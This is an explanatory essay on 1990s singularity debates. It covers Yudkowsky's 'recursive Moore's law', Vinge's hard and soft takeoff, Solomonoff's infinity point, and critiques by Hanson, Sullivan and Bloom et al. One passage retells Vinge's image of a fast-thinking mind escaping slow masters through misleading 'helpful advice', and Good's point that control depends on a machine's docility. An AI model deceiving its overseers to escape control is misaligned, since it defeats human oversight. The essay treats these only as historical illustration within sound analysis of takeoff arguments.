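# Eliezer Yudkowsky's early singularity argument: faster computers, self-improving AI and rapid takeoff

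## What "singularity" meant in the 1990s, and who was arguing about it

The technological Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arises through technology. In the 1980s and 1990s the idea drew a small following of computer scientists, economists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. They disagreed about whether and how soon it would come, and how fast the world would change afterward. They also meant many different things by "singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a seventeen-year-old American, joined them in 1996. He argued that if computers came to do the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of their speed should take half as long as the one before.

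### Fast chips and fast minds

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, the number grows roughly a thousandfold in two decades. In the 1990s people applied the law loosely to computer speed or to the amount of computing a dollar buys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), put the doubling time of processor speed at about 18 months.

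Computer speed is usually measured in operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers. Several researchers tried to estimate the brain's speed in the same units, based on how much work its nerve cells do. A computer that reaches the estimate counts as human-equivalent hardware, even if nobody can program it to think. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared such estimates with the trend in hardware and made a case that superhuman artificial intelligence would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

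A mind running on a computer would have an advantage over any brain because it would think faster on a faster machine. Subjective time measures how much thinking a mind gets done, so a mind running at twice human speed lives through two subjective years in one calendar year. The most literal way to get such a mind would be uploading, which means running a copy of a particular human brain as software. Uploading would require copying the brain faithfully, but not understanding how it produces intelligence.

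### Good's machine and Vinge's thirty years

The statistician I. J. Good gave the central idea its classic form in 1965, in a passage that Sandberg (2009) quotes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century.

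Even if a better designer makes better designs, this short argument leaves open how much better each design will be than the last and how long the work will take. If improvements become harder to find as fast as the designers become smarter, the result may be steady progress rather than an explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied dates. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He would be surprised, he added, if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways for it to happen:

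- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend in large part on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady curve of hardware progress.

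He argued by analogy that rapid change would follow. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, which tests everything in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such experiments at far higher speeds would get about as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and he saw no reason why they couldn't create still more intelligent minds even faster. The analogy makes a large jump in pace imaginable, but it rests on a single earlier case, so we can't use it to estimate the size of the next jump.

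Vinge did not think speed alone made a mind profoundly superior. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would feel like half a minute to the masters, and given years to think, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to an escape. Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, and he doubted that clock speed could produce it. A dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of doggy living, might never arrive at one human insight.

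Vinge also acknowledged that his forecast might fail. He reported that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. With a doubling every 18 months, computers make up a factor of a thousand in about 15 years and a factor of ten billion in about 50, so if that pace held, the disagreement would affect only the date. But Vinge feared that under the pessimistic estimate, the hardware curves might flatten in the early 2000s because nobody would have found a way to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Moore's law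 depended on designers, and continuing it would eventually require automating their work.

### One word, several claims

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea properly examined. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* says he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians mailing list, where amateurs and academics argued on equal terms. The Extropians were part of transhumanism, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, described the movement as "fractious" and "quasi-utopian".

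Bostrom was one of the thirteen. His *Singularity and Predictability* (1998) begins by distinguishing at least three things that "singularity" might mean. "Verticality" is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. "Unpredictability" is a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what we can deduce directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity.

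Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling. He doubted unpredictability even if the other two held. He argued that superintelligent beings would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several of them competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict something about their behaviour. Their makers could also influence their values, and a mind with great power will shape the world to fit its values. This assumes that the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom admitted that a serious mistake could undermine the prediction. His practical objection is harder to answer. If we could know nothing at all about the world after the Singularity, we would have no grounds for trying to bring it about in one way rather than another.

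Vinge softened his position on two of the three. He replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he replaced "unknowable" with "qualitatively less understandable". That left superintelligence as the core of his concept.

Hanson (1998) accepted the singularity in the sense of superintelligence but found no good argument for verticality. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a message sent to the list on 7 September, he granted that superhuman artificial intelligence may well appear eventually, if our descendants survive and go on improving their technology for another billion years. He disputed the timetable of superhuman machines within a few decades and a transformed world a few years after that. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and raised two difficulties. Over the hundred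 thousand years that ended a century before he wrote, progress had sped up greatly while the only processor, the human brain, kept the same speed. Over the following century, computers had become enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

Hal Finney, a regular on the list, answered that many things affect the rate of progress, and that computers might still be too weak to contribute much. The exchange is in a selection of the list's posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Finney expected the world's total computing power to overtake its total brainpower in a few decades. If programs could by then solve problems as people do, he thought, the ability to solve problems might grow along with the hardware. Hanson replied that even this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, if computing power kept growing at its present rate. Yudkowsky's whole argument,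 however, was that the rate would not stay the same once computers did the research.

Nine years later, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky (2007) made his own division of the discussion into three "schools", each with a core claim and a bolder version of it.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so we can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
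| Event horizon | Minds that surpass ours will make the future different in kind | Only an equally clever mind could know what they would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds improved by technology can improve the technology that improves minds | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence soon follows | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

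Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict the state of computing in 2099. An adherent of the strong event horizon must object that no human can foresee what such machines will do, and an adherent of the strong intelligence explosion must object that the old doubling time will no longer hold. The event horizon is the same idea as Bostrom's unpredictability. Accelerating change is a weaker claim than verticality, because a steady exponential never turns vertical.

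Other meanings were also in use, and Sandberg counted nine. One, which he found in the Extropians' own list of frequently asked questions, is nearly the reverse of the rest. In this sense, the singularity is the inflection point at which technological growth is fastest and about to slow down.

The mathematical meaning caused the most confusion. In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where a function goes to infinity. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, but growth with a finite-time singularity follows a formula that does so at a definite date. World population once seemed to grow this way, and several researchers fitted it to the formula C/(T − t), where C is a constant and t is the current year. As t approaches T, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the result grows without limit. Sandberg notes in the book version of his survey, *Models of Technological Singularity*, that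 population has not followed the curve since 1970. He complains that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because of its name, although few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible.

In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted to the list a letter from March 2000 explaining how the singularity came to be associated with infinity. By his account, the word was first a mathematical term and was then applied to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Vinge borrowed it for the point where our extrapolations break down. Other people then drew all kinds of graphs that ran off to infinity and called those singularities too. Yudkowsky admitted that he had speculated "half-seriously" along such lines himself. He insisted that the word really meant that minds greater than ours would arise and that our predictions would fail because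 of them.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to far greater ability. In a post of 16 September 1998, Vinge divided the possible futures into three: no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. He gave no durations, but a hard takeoff is usually understood to take hours to months and a soft one years to decades.

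He thought the speed of takeoff would depend on the mechanism. He saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff with artificial intelligence. Intelligence amplification, his term for people made cleverer by their machines, might develop slowly and then explosively. The "Metaman" scenario, in which humanity and its technology grow together into a kind of superorganism, would probably mean a very gentle takeoff. He liked uploads because they sidestep most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, but in their most conservative form they offered only weak superhumanity, meaning the same people running faster.

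He then ranked the outcomes, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. He considered the most probable to be a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning one arising from large numbers of small connected computing devices. The second most probable was no Singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third.

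The order of the list is odd, with the most violent outcome first, nothing happening at all second, and the gentler scenarios after both. It makes more sense if Vinge saw software as the main obstacle, because events might then run away very quickly if people learned to master complexity, but faster chips would help little if they did not. The post gives no probabilities and hardly any argument for the order, so it is evidence of little beyond what a well-informed enthusiast believed in 1998. Hanson, who had hoped to pin down a definite theory, replied the same day with "O.K. Uncle." He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. Vinge had opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but would not defend them.

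Another member, Damien Sullivan, argued that the singularity might already have happened. Language, money, writing and law had long ago let people form companies that do things no single person can understand, and nobody fully understands a Boeing 747. On that view, superhuman intelligence has existed for some time without runaway growth.

### Yudkowsky's announcement

Yudkowsky had joined the list well before Hanson's debate, bringing his own analysis, which Hanson spent part of September 1998 trying to keep out of the discussion. Hanson thought this analysis depended on a few big breakthroughs, whereas he expected progress in artificial intelligence to require many small insights.

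On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced two new web pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)". The first, "Algernon's Law", was about raising human intelligence with existing technology. He wrote that the second, "Staring Into the Singularity", was meant to drive home how utterly incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be, and to explain why it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

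At seventeen, Yudkowsky held nearly the strongest version of the unpredictability view, which he later attributed to Vinge's school rather than his own. Yet he was completely confident that the Singularity was worth hurrying towards. Bostrom's 1998 objection has some force here, because a person who can know nothing of what lies beyond the Singularity has no more reason to hurry towards it than to avoid it. The page's argument about computing speed does not depend on Yudkowsky's advice to hurry.

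## The argument that computers will speed up their own improvement

Two days before he announced the page, Yudkowsky tried its central argument on Hanson in a dispute over whether smarter beings would go on to create still smarter ones. Hanson said that this depends on how fast the task gets harder. Yudkowsky replied that computer power doubles every two years, then every two *subjective* years, and goes to infinity four years after computers match human researchers. He called this "recursive Moore's Law" and claimed that it would outpace any rise in difficulty, even without greater intelligence.

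"Staring Into the Singularity" gave the reasoning at more length, and its wording changed from version to version. In the passage that Hanson quoted in 1998, Yudkowsky first extends the old rate of progress until computers match the brain, then calls this projection very pessimistic. He argues that computer speeds double because researchers find ways to make computers faster, not because of some physical law, and that by then some of the researchers will be computers. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, asked what happens when AIs do the research if computing speeds double every two years. The blogger Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted a three-line answer. In the first line, computing speed doubles every two years. The second adds "of work", and the third changes "years" to "subjective years".

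### The premises

Those small changes of wording carry most of the argument. Set out in full, with T for the doubling time, it has five premises:

1. Computer speed doubles every T years while humans do the research.
2. A doubling takes T years of researchers' work, and the calendar matters only because humans work at a fixed speed.
3. Machines can do that work as well as human researchers can.
4. The machines' working speed rises with their hardware, so on chips twice as fast they do two years' work in one.
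5. Nothing else limits the pace. Each doubling takes as much work as the one before, and nothing apart from that work takes up time or runs out.

Only the first premise comes from observation, and people disagreed about the doubling time it used. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, objected that the doubling time was 18 months, and ten days later Yudkowsky was using that figure too. Both figures were in use because, according to Bostrom, the doubling time had been two years until it shortened in the early 1980s.

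The argument depends on its second premise to predict an explosion rather than a continuing trend. Hanson replied at once that this premise needed "a bit more detailed argument". William Kitchen tried to reconstruct one. He reasoned that the familiar doubling time for chips reflects the work of designers whose minds don't get faster. If the designers sped up along with the chips, the doubling time would stay constant in their subjective years but get shorter in calendar years.

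Kitchen then rejected his own reconstruction. Designers already used simulators, automatic layout tools and other software that ran better on each new generation of machines, and the number of designers had grown considerably over the decades. So the effort behind each doubling had not been constant. He expected intelligent machines to produce a curve much like the existing one, perhaps with a shorter doubling time, but not a doubling time that kept shrinking.

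Yudkowsky later gave a partial answer to the point about tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he guessed that if Intel's engineers could use computers from 2018, the doubling time would fall from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, because computing power was not what held them back. He admitted that one would have to ask someone at Intel. If the guess is right, better tools did little to speed up the designers, which supports the second premise. But it does not address the growing number of designers, an objection Hanson pressed in 1998.

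The second premise is certainly true in one case, when everything involved in making chips runs twice as fast, including the people, the experiments and the factories. A year would then yield twice the progress, because the same work would take half the time. Yudkowsky's scenario speeds up only the researchers, so the argument needs the fifth premise, which assumes that everything else keeps up.

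The argument also relies on its third premise more than it seems to. Hanson had objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. Kitchen replied that it need not be, because the scenario begins with machines that are already about as intelligent as people and from there needs only more speed. The argument therefore doesn't explain how to build such machines.

### Adding up the doublings

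Suppose that machines match human researchers at time zero and take over the work. They begin at human speed, so the first doubling takes T years. They then run twice as fast and get through the next T years of work in T/2 calendar years. The doubling after that takes T/4, and so on. The total is

T + T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + …

The terms after the first add up to half of the whole series. If the first term is T and the whole is X, then X = T + X/2, which gives X = 2T, so infinitely many doublings take twice as long as the first.

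For T = 2 years the total is four years, as in Yudkowsky's message of 16 November. For T = 18 months it is three years. Yudkowsky (1996) gave that figure in *Nanotechnology* on 28 November, in an open letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. The passage that Hanson quoted also gives a total of four years, since its doublings take two years, one year and six months, and infinity follows six months later.

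With T = 2 the schedule runs as follows.

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Calendar time since the start | Subjective time since the start | Speed reached (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3½ years | 6 years | 8 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 20 years | about a thousand |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | 40 years | about a million |
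| 30th | 0.1 second | 4 years less 0.1 second | 60 years | about a billion |

The runaway appears only in calendar time. In the column for subjective time, each doubling takes the machines two years, so they need forty years to become a million times faster, as long as humans would need under ordinary Moore's law.

### The same argument as a continuous curve

The steps above contain a hidden delay, because the machines finish a whole doubling before they move to the faster hardware. Suppose instead that they benefit from each small improvement as soon as they make it. Let S be computer speed, with S = 1 when the machines match human researchers. Ordinary Moore's law is

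dS/dt = (ln 2 / T) × S,

where dS/dt is the rate at which speed grows and ln 2, about 0.693, is the factor that makes S double every T years. Researchers who work S times as fast make progress S times as fast, so the right-hand side gains another S:

dS/dt = (ln 2 / T) × S².

The solution is S = 1 / (1 − t × ln 2 / T). S goes to infinity as t approaches T / ln 2, which is about 2.9 years for T = 2 years and about 2.2 years for T = 18 months. S equals a constant divided by the time remaining until that point, the same form researchers once fitted to world population.

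Each doubling still takes half as long as the one before, but it takes only about 72 per cent as long as in the stepped version, because the machines get faster while they are working on it. The first takes 1.44 years instead of two. If the machines instead upgraded only when new hardware was four times as fast, their speed would become infinite later, after five years and four months. How often they upgrade changes the date, but their speed still becomes infinite in a finite time as long as the five premises hold.

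Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through the continuous case. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = exp(W), where W is the world's knowledge and V is computer speed. If computers alone produce knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is the curve just derived. He thought it more realistic for humans to keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them. In his solution, speed then becomes infinite exactly T years after the computers' contribution equals the humans', so the humans' work shortens the wait from 2.9 years to two.

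Moravec also called his assumption that V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". It treats innovations as independent, so that each one multiplies the effect of all the others, but much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. The equations still reached infinity in a finite time when he replaced W in the exponential with its square root, or even its fourth root, and when speed rose with the square of knowledge. When speed rose only in proportion to knowledge, they gave ordinary exponential growth.

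He found the range between those last two cases hard to analyze, but the boundary is easy to find for simple powers. If speed grows as knowledge raised to any power above one, even 1.01, the model reaches infinity at a finite date. The argument therefore requires the gains from research to stay above a threshold, but it doesn't require each doubling to take exactly the same work. Algebra can't settle whether chip research meets that threshold.

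### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who studied how machines could learn general rules from examples, had derived a similar infinity eleven years before Yudkowsky. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that this cost falls faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. He asked what happens once people can buy artificial computer scientists.

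His model has two moving quantities. The size of the computer science community is c, and the computing power that a dollar buys is x, and both equal 1 at the start. R is yearly spending on machines, measured so that R = 1 would, at starting prices, buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year. Then

dc/dt = R × x,

because the community grows by whatever the money buys, and

d(ln x)/dt = A × c,

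because a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Setting A at ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173, gives a halving of cost every four years as long as c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and therefore

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The square is back, and with it the infinity. For any positive R, the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date. Solomonoff put the wait at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Solving the equation afresh gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his small numerical slips change nothing.)

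He assumed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would equal the computer science community. Those machines would have cost 100 billion dollars in 1985, but only 100 million after forty years of falling prices. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, so the "infinity point" would come about eleven years later.

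Solomonoff's model is more careful than Yudkowsky's because it includes the cost of the machines, so a smaller budget delays the date. But it relies on the number of artificial researchers, whereas Yudkowsky relied on speed. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits Solomonoff with the argument for what he calls a "speed explosion", and notes that Solomonoff also discusses a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Solomonoff's equations describe a population explosion, since c counts researchers.

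This makes Solomonoff's version harder to defend in one respect. A researcher who thinks twice as fast does two years' work in one, but two researchers may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. In an afterthought to the paper, however, Solomonoff argued that a machine n times as large would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists must compress theirs into words.

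### What the infinity means

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that when one turns up in science, it usually means that the equations break down near that point. He thought the weak spot was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling forever. It had fallen so far only because radically new technologies replaced old ones, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more coming, but for those beyond them "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

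He settled for the more modest claim that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. With R = 0.1, his equations do give that result, but c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point. By then a dollar must buy nearly 9,000 times as much computing as at the start, on top of the thousandfold gain of the previous forty years. The forecast of hundredfold growth therefore relies on the equations almost up to the point where they must fail.

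Yudkowsky's formula predicts infinite computing speed four years after machines match human researchers. No computer can be infinitely fast, so at least one of his premises must fail by then. We can't tell from the formula which one will fail, or whether it will fail at the second doubling or the thirtieth.

The fifth premise looks the weakest. At the twentieth doubling, the machines would have two minutes to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and move onto it. If three months of every two-year cycle go to work that faster thinking can't shorten, the doubling time never falls below three months, and speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. It would still grow exponentially, eventually increasing sixteenfold every year instead of about 1.4-fold. The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the cycle can't be shortened.

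Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics prevent the doublings from continuing forever. He argues that the process might still carry speed and intelligence to their physical limits, and he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near them. This is reasonable if physics stops the process, but money, manufacturing or the growing difficulty of the research could stop it first. In that case, the distance to the physical limits doesn't show how far the process will get.

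Papworth was less patient with the argument, which reminded her of a joke forecast that, at current rates of growth, Elvis impersonators would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison shows the danger of extrapolating a trend too far, but it leaves out the feedback in Yudkowsky's argument. He had given a reason for the trend in computing to steepen, which was that better computers would speed up the development of their successors. Having more Elvis impersonators does not make it easier to produce others.

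### How seriously Yudkowsky took it

On 16 November 1996 Yudkowsky offered recursive Moore's law as a decisive reply to Hanson. Twelve days later, in his open letter, he called the arguments he had just given "totally implausible". He thought them too optimistic because things that double tend to run out of room or food, so "a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in 4 days". He also thought them too pessimistic because an intelligent machine, unlike bacteria, might look for a way round the obstacle.

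Within a few days Yudkowsky was helping to plan a form letter to spread the idea of the Singularity. He recommended the doubling argument as the easiest to understand and an "attention-catcher". When somebody questioned whether it could predict anything, he replied in capitals that this was not philosophy but "memetic engineering", the deliberate design of ideas that spread. Damien Sullivan told him that this would backfire, because the people most worth reaching were the most likely to think about what they read. If they found the extension of Moore's law silly, Sullivan said, they would trust the rest of the letter less.

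In September 1998 Hanson called Yudkowsky's passage the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and set out his objections. Yudkowsky replied the same day that the passage was an introduction to explosive growth and positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said that the scenario was not plausible, and that nothing justified an endless series of eighteen-month doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as human researchers. He added that he had called it pessimistic because it ignored nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

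Those concessions cover most of the argument. The assumption of endless doublings is part of the fifth premise, and the assumptions of equal abilities and doubling time are part of the second and third. Chalmers noted that the page was labeled "obsolete" by 2010, and Yudkowsky's later work did not endorse the argument from hardware trends.

### The least-case defence

Yudkowsky still thought the scenario was useful as a "least-case argument". He asked whether his reader would accept that the world would look incomprehensible to us in a million or a billion years. Anyone who says yes already believes that such a change is possible, and only assumes that it will come at a comfortable, human pace. But once AIs can affect the speed of progress, a billion years of subjective time might pass in a short calendar time, so the pace of human history is no longer a guide. Faster progress would also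 produce faster researchers, and he claimed that anyone who works with positive feedback knows that it "vastly speeds things up".

A least case has to be a lower bound. If even the slowest credible scenario leads to a runaway, so will the real course of events, provided that every simplification in the scenario errs on the slow side. Leaving out better minds and better technologies does make the scenario too slow, but assuming endless doublings makes it too fast, and assuming that machines match people at research may do the same. A scenario with errors in both directions sets no minimum, as Yudkowsky himself had said in 1996, so the defence does not establish a lower bound on how fast computers will improve.

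A weaker claim holds even without the feedback. Suppose that machines match human researchers and that hardware then keeps doubling in speed every two years, with no help from them. After twenty years, the same minds would run about a thousand times as fast and live through about a thousand subjective years in each calendar year. Human history couldn't predict how soon they would achieve whatever they can achieve by thinking alone. This still assumes that somebody can build such machines and that Moore's law lasts for another ten doublings, but not that doubling times keep shrinking or that speed becomes infinite. It supports what Yudkowsky said about the human pace of progress, but it offers much less support for his claims about chips, because people can't make chips by thinking alone.

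His appeal to positive feedback is weaker than he made it sound, because feedback can also fade. If each improvement makes possible another half as large, the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement. This is the same series that produced the four years, with the halving applied to the gains instead of the waiting times. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan pointed out that a feedback loop already existed in 1998, since engineers used each chip to design a faster one. He could see how handing the creative part to computers would continue the process, and asked, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

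Yudkowsky's own confidence had another source. In the same message of September 1998 he wrote that, given computing power equal to the brain's and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With a substantial fraction of the existing Internet, he wrote, it might take him ten years, even if no other field made any progress. He believed that the Singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it". This claim was about writing software and did not depend on chips getting faster.

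## Do faster researchers produce faster chips at the same rate?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that researchers who work twice as fast will double the speed of computers in half the time. Nobody in 1998 could test this directly, because no researcher had ever started working twice as fast. But the number of researchers had changed a great deal, so Hanson used that instead in his message of 18 September 1998. If the doubling time depends on how much thought goes into the work, then adding researchers should also have shortened the doubling time.

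### More people, much the same doubling time

Hanson could not tell from Yudkowsky's passage whose thought was supposed to count. It might be all human thinking, with or without computers. The opening of the passage supports this reading, because it adds up the computing power of the whole planet, brains included. But humanity had grown enormously over a long period in which computer hardware did not improve at all. It had also tripled since 1930. Under strict proportionality, doubling times should have fallen by two-thirds over that period, but Bostrom reported a fall from two years to about 18 months. Hanson also wondered why the planetary total left out animal brains.

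Alternatively, only thinking about computer hardware might count. This fits the argument better, because its machines replace chip researchers, not humanity in general. Hanson objected that doubling times over the previous half-century had not shortened in proportion to the number of people doing such research, though he was unsure of the numbers and asked whether anyone had figures. He also asked whether computing would have progressed much faster around 1700 if many people had worked on it, and whether anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if the number of computer researchers doubled next year.

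A crowd of computer researchers in 1700 would have had no electronics to work with, and thinking harder about computers would not have supplied them. Doubling the staff in a single year leads to duplicated work and waiting, the same problems that Solomonoff's growing community of artificial researchers faces.

Yudkowsky's machines partly escape the second problem because they get faster rather than more numerous. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the difference with a saying from software development that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He adds that a fast processor can simulate several slower ones running in parallel, but several slow ones can't always replace a fast one. Hanson's evidence therefore casts less doubt on the gains from faster researchers than on the gains from more researchers. The problem of 1700 remains, because faster thinkers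 still have to wait for whatever they can't produce by thinking.

Eleven days earlier, Hal Finney had defended Vinge by comparing the world's total computing power with its total brainpower, an argument close to the first reading. In his comparison, total computing power grows faster than Moore's law alone, because the economy produces more machines while each machine gets faster. As long as brains make up nearly all of the combined power, even huge gains in computing barely change the total, which would explain why progress had not yet sped up.

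Finney also expected laboratories to produce new ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth. The same limit applies to faster chips, since a new design doesn't speed up any computer until a factory turns it into chips.

### Chips already help to design chips

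In the passage that Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky attributed the existing rate of progress to "constant, unenhanced minds". Damien Sullivan objected the same day that chip designers' minds were neither constant nor unenhanced, because they used the layout and simulation software that Kitchen had also pointed to. He doubted that engineers could have designed the chips of 1998 without the previous generation, at least not in two years. They might not have managed it at all if a processor like Intel's Pentium Pro was too complicated for a person to keep track of, even with lots of paper.

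Sullivan also thought it was misleading to compare all computing with all human thought, because most human intelligence goes into seeing, hearing, talking and "surviving office politics" rather than the fields where computers matter. He wanted to compare the power of the chips an Intel engineer uses with the amount of thought the engineer can actually give to a design, but he did not know how to make the estimate.

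Instead he roughly divided a designer's work into thinking up possibilities, evaluating them and remembering the results. People had already moved much of the remembering to paper and much of the evaluating to computers, which left them free to think up ideas.

The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) takes the objection further. It argues that Moore's law depends on people, culture, machines and networks, and that only the people have stayed roughly the same. Even they have better "cultural software" than their grandparents, which the post connects with the Flynn effect, the long rise in average intelligence test scores. It concludes that intelligence is already exploding, and that it is far too crude to describe a period of human progress followed by a period of machine progress. The first conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Chips have helped design chips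 for decades, but growth has remained exponential with a steady doubling time instead of one that keeps shrinking.

Sullivan's point weakens the argument. Suppose that half of the progress on each new chip comes from simulation and layout software. That half already speeds up with every generation, and the two-year doubling already includes the benefit. When machines replace the human designers, only the other half starts to speed up. Replacing them still matters, because people were the part of the process that never got faster, but doubling chip speed no longer doubles the pace of research compared with the old trend.

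The size of the software's share is uncertain. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years ahead would shorten Intel's doubling time by only a month, which suggests the share is small. Sullivan doubted that engineers could design new chips without earlier ones, which suggests it is large. Both could be right if engineers need the computers they have but would gain little from better ones.

### Eighteen times the research

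In 2017, Bloom, Jones and colleagues supplied the figures Hanson had asked for nineteen years earlier. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares progress with research effort in several areas, including semiconductors, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep improving the technology by a fixed percentage every year, which is almost exactly what Yudkowsky assumed about chips.

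To measure the effort behind Moore's law, they collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment worldwide. They divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers. It differs from a head count because firms also spend research money on equipment and materials. One advantage is that if firms expand by hiring weaker researchers at lower pay, the measure rises by less than the number of staff.

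Between 1971 and 2014 the number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Bloom, Jones and colleagues also put the increase at more than 18 times in their published article (2020). Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year, doubling about every two years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, at an average of 6.8 per cent a year. Hanson had been right about the direction: if progress had kept pace with effort, chips would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

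The factor depends on what counts as chip research. Firms branch out, and the share of Intel's patents that concerned semiconductors fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by its own semiconductor share, the industry's effort rose only eightfold. Their highest count for the industry gives a factor of 26. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but this mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971.

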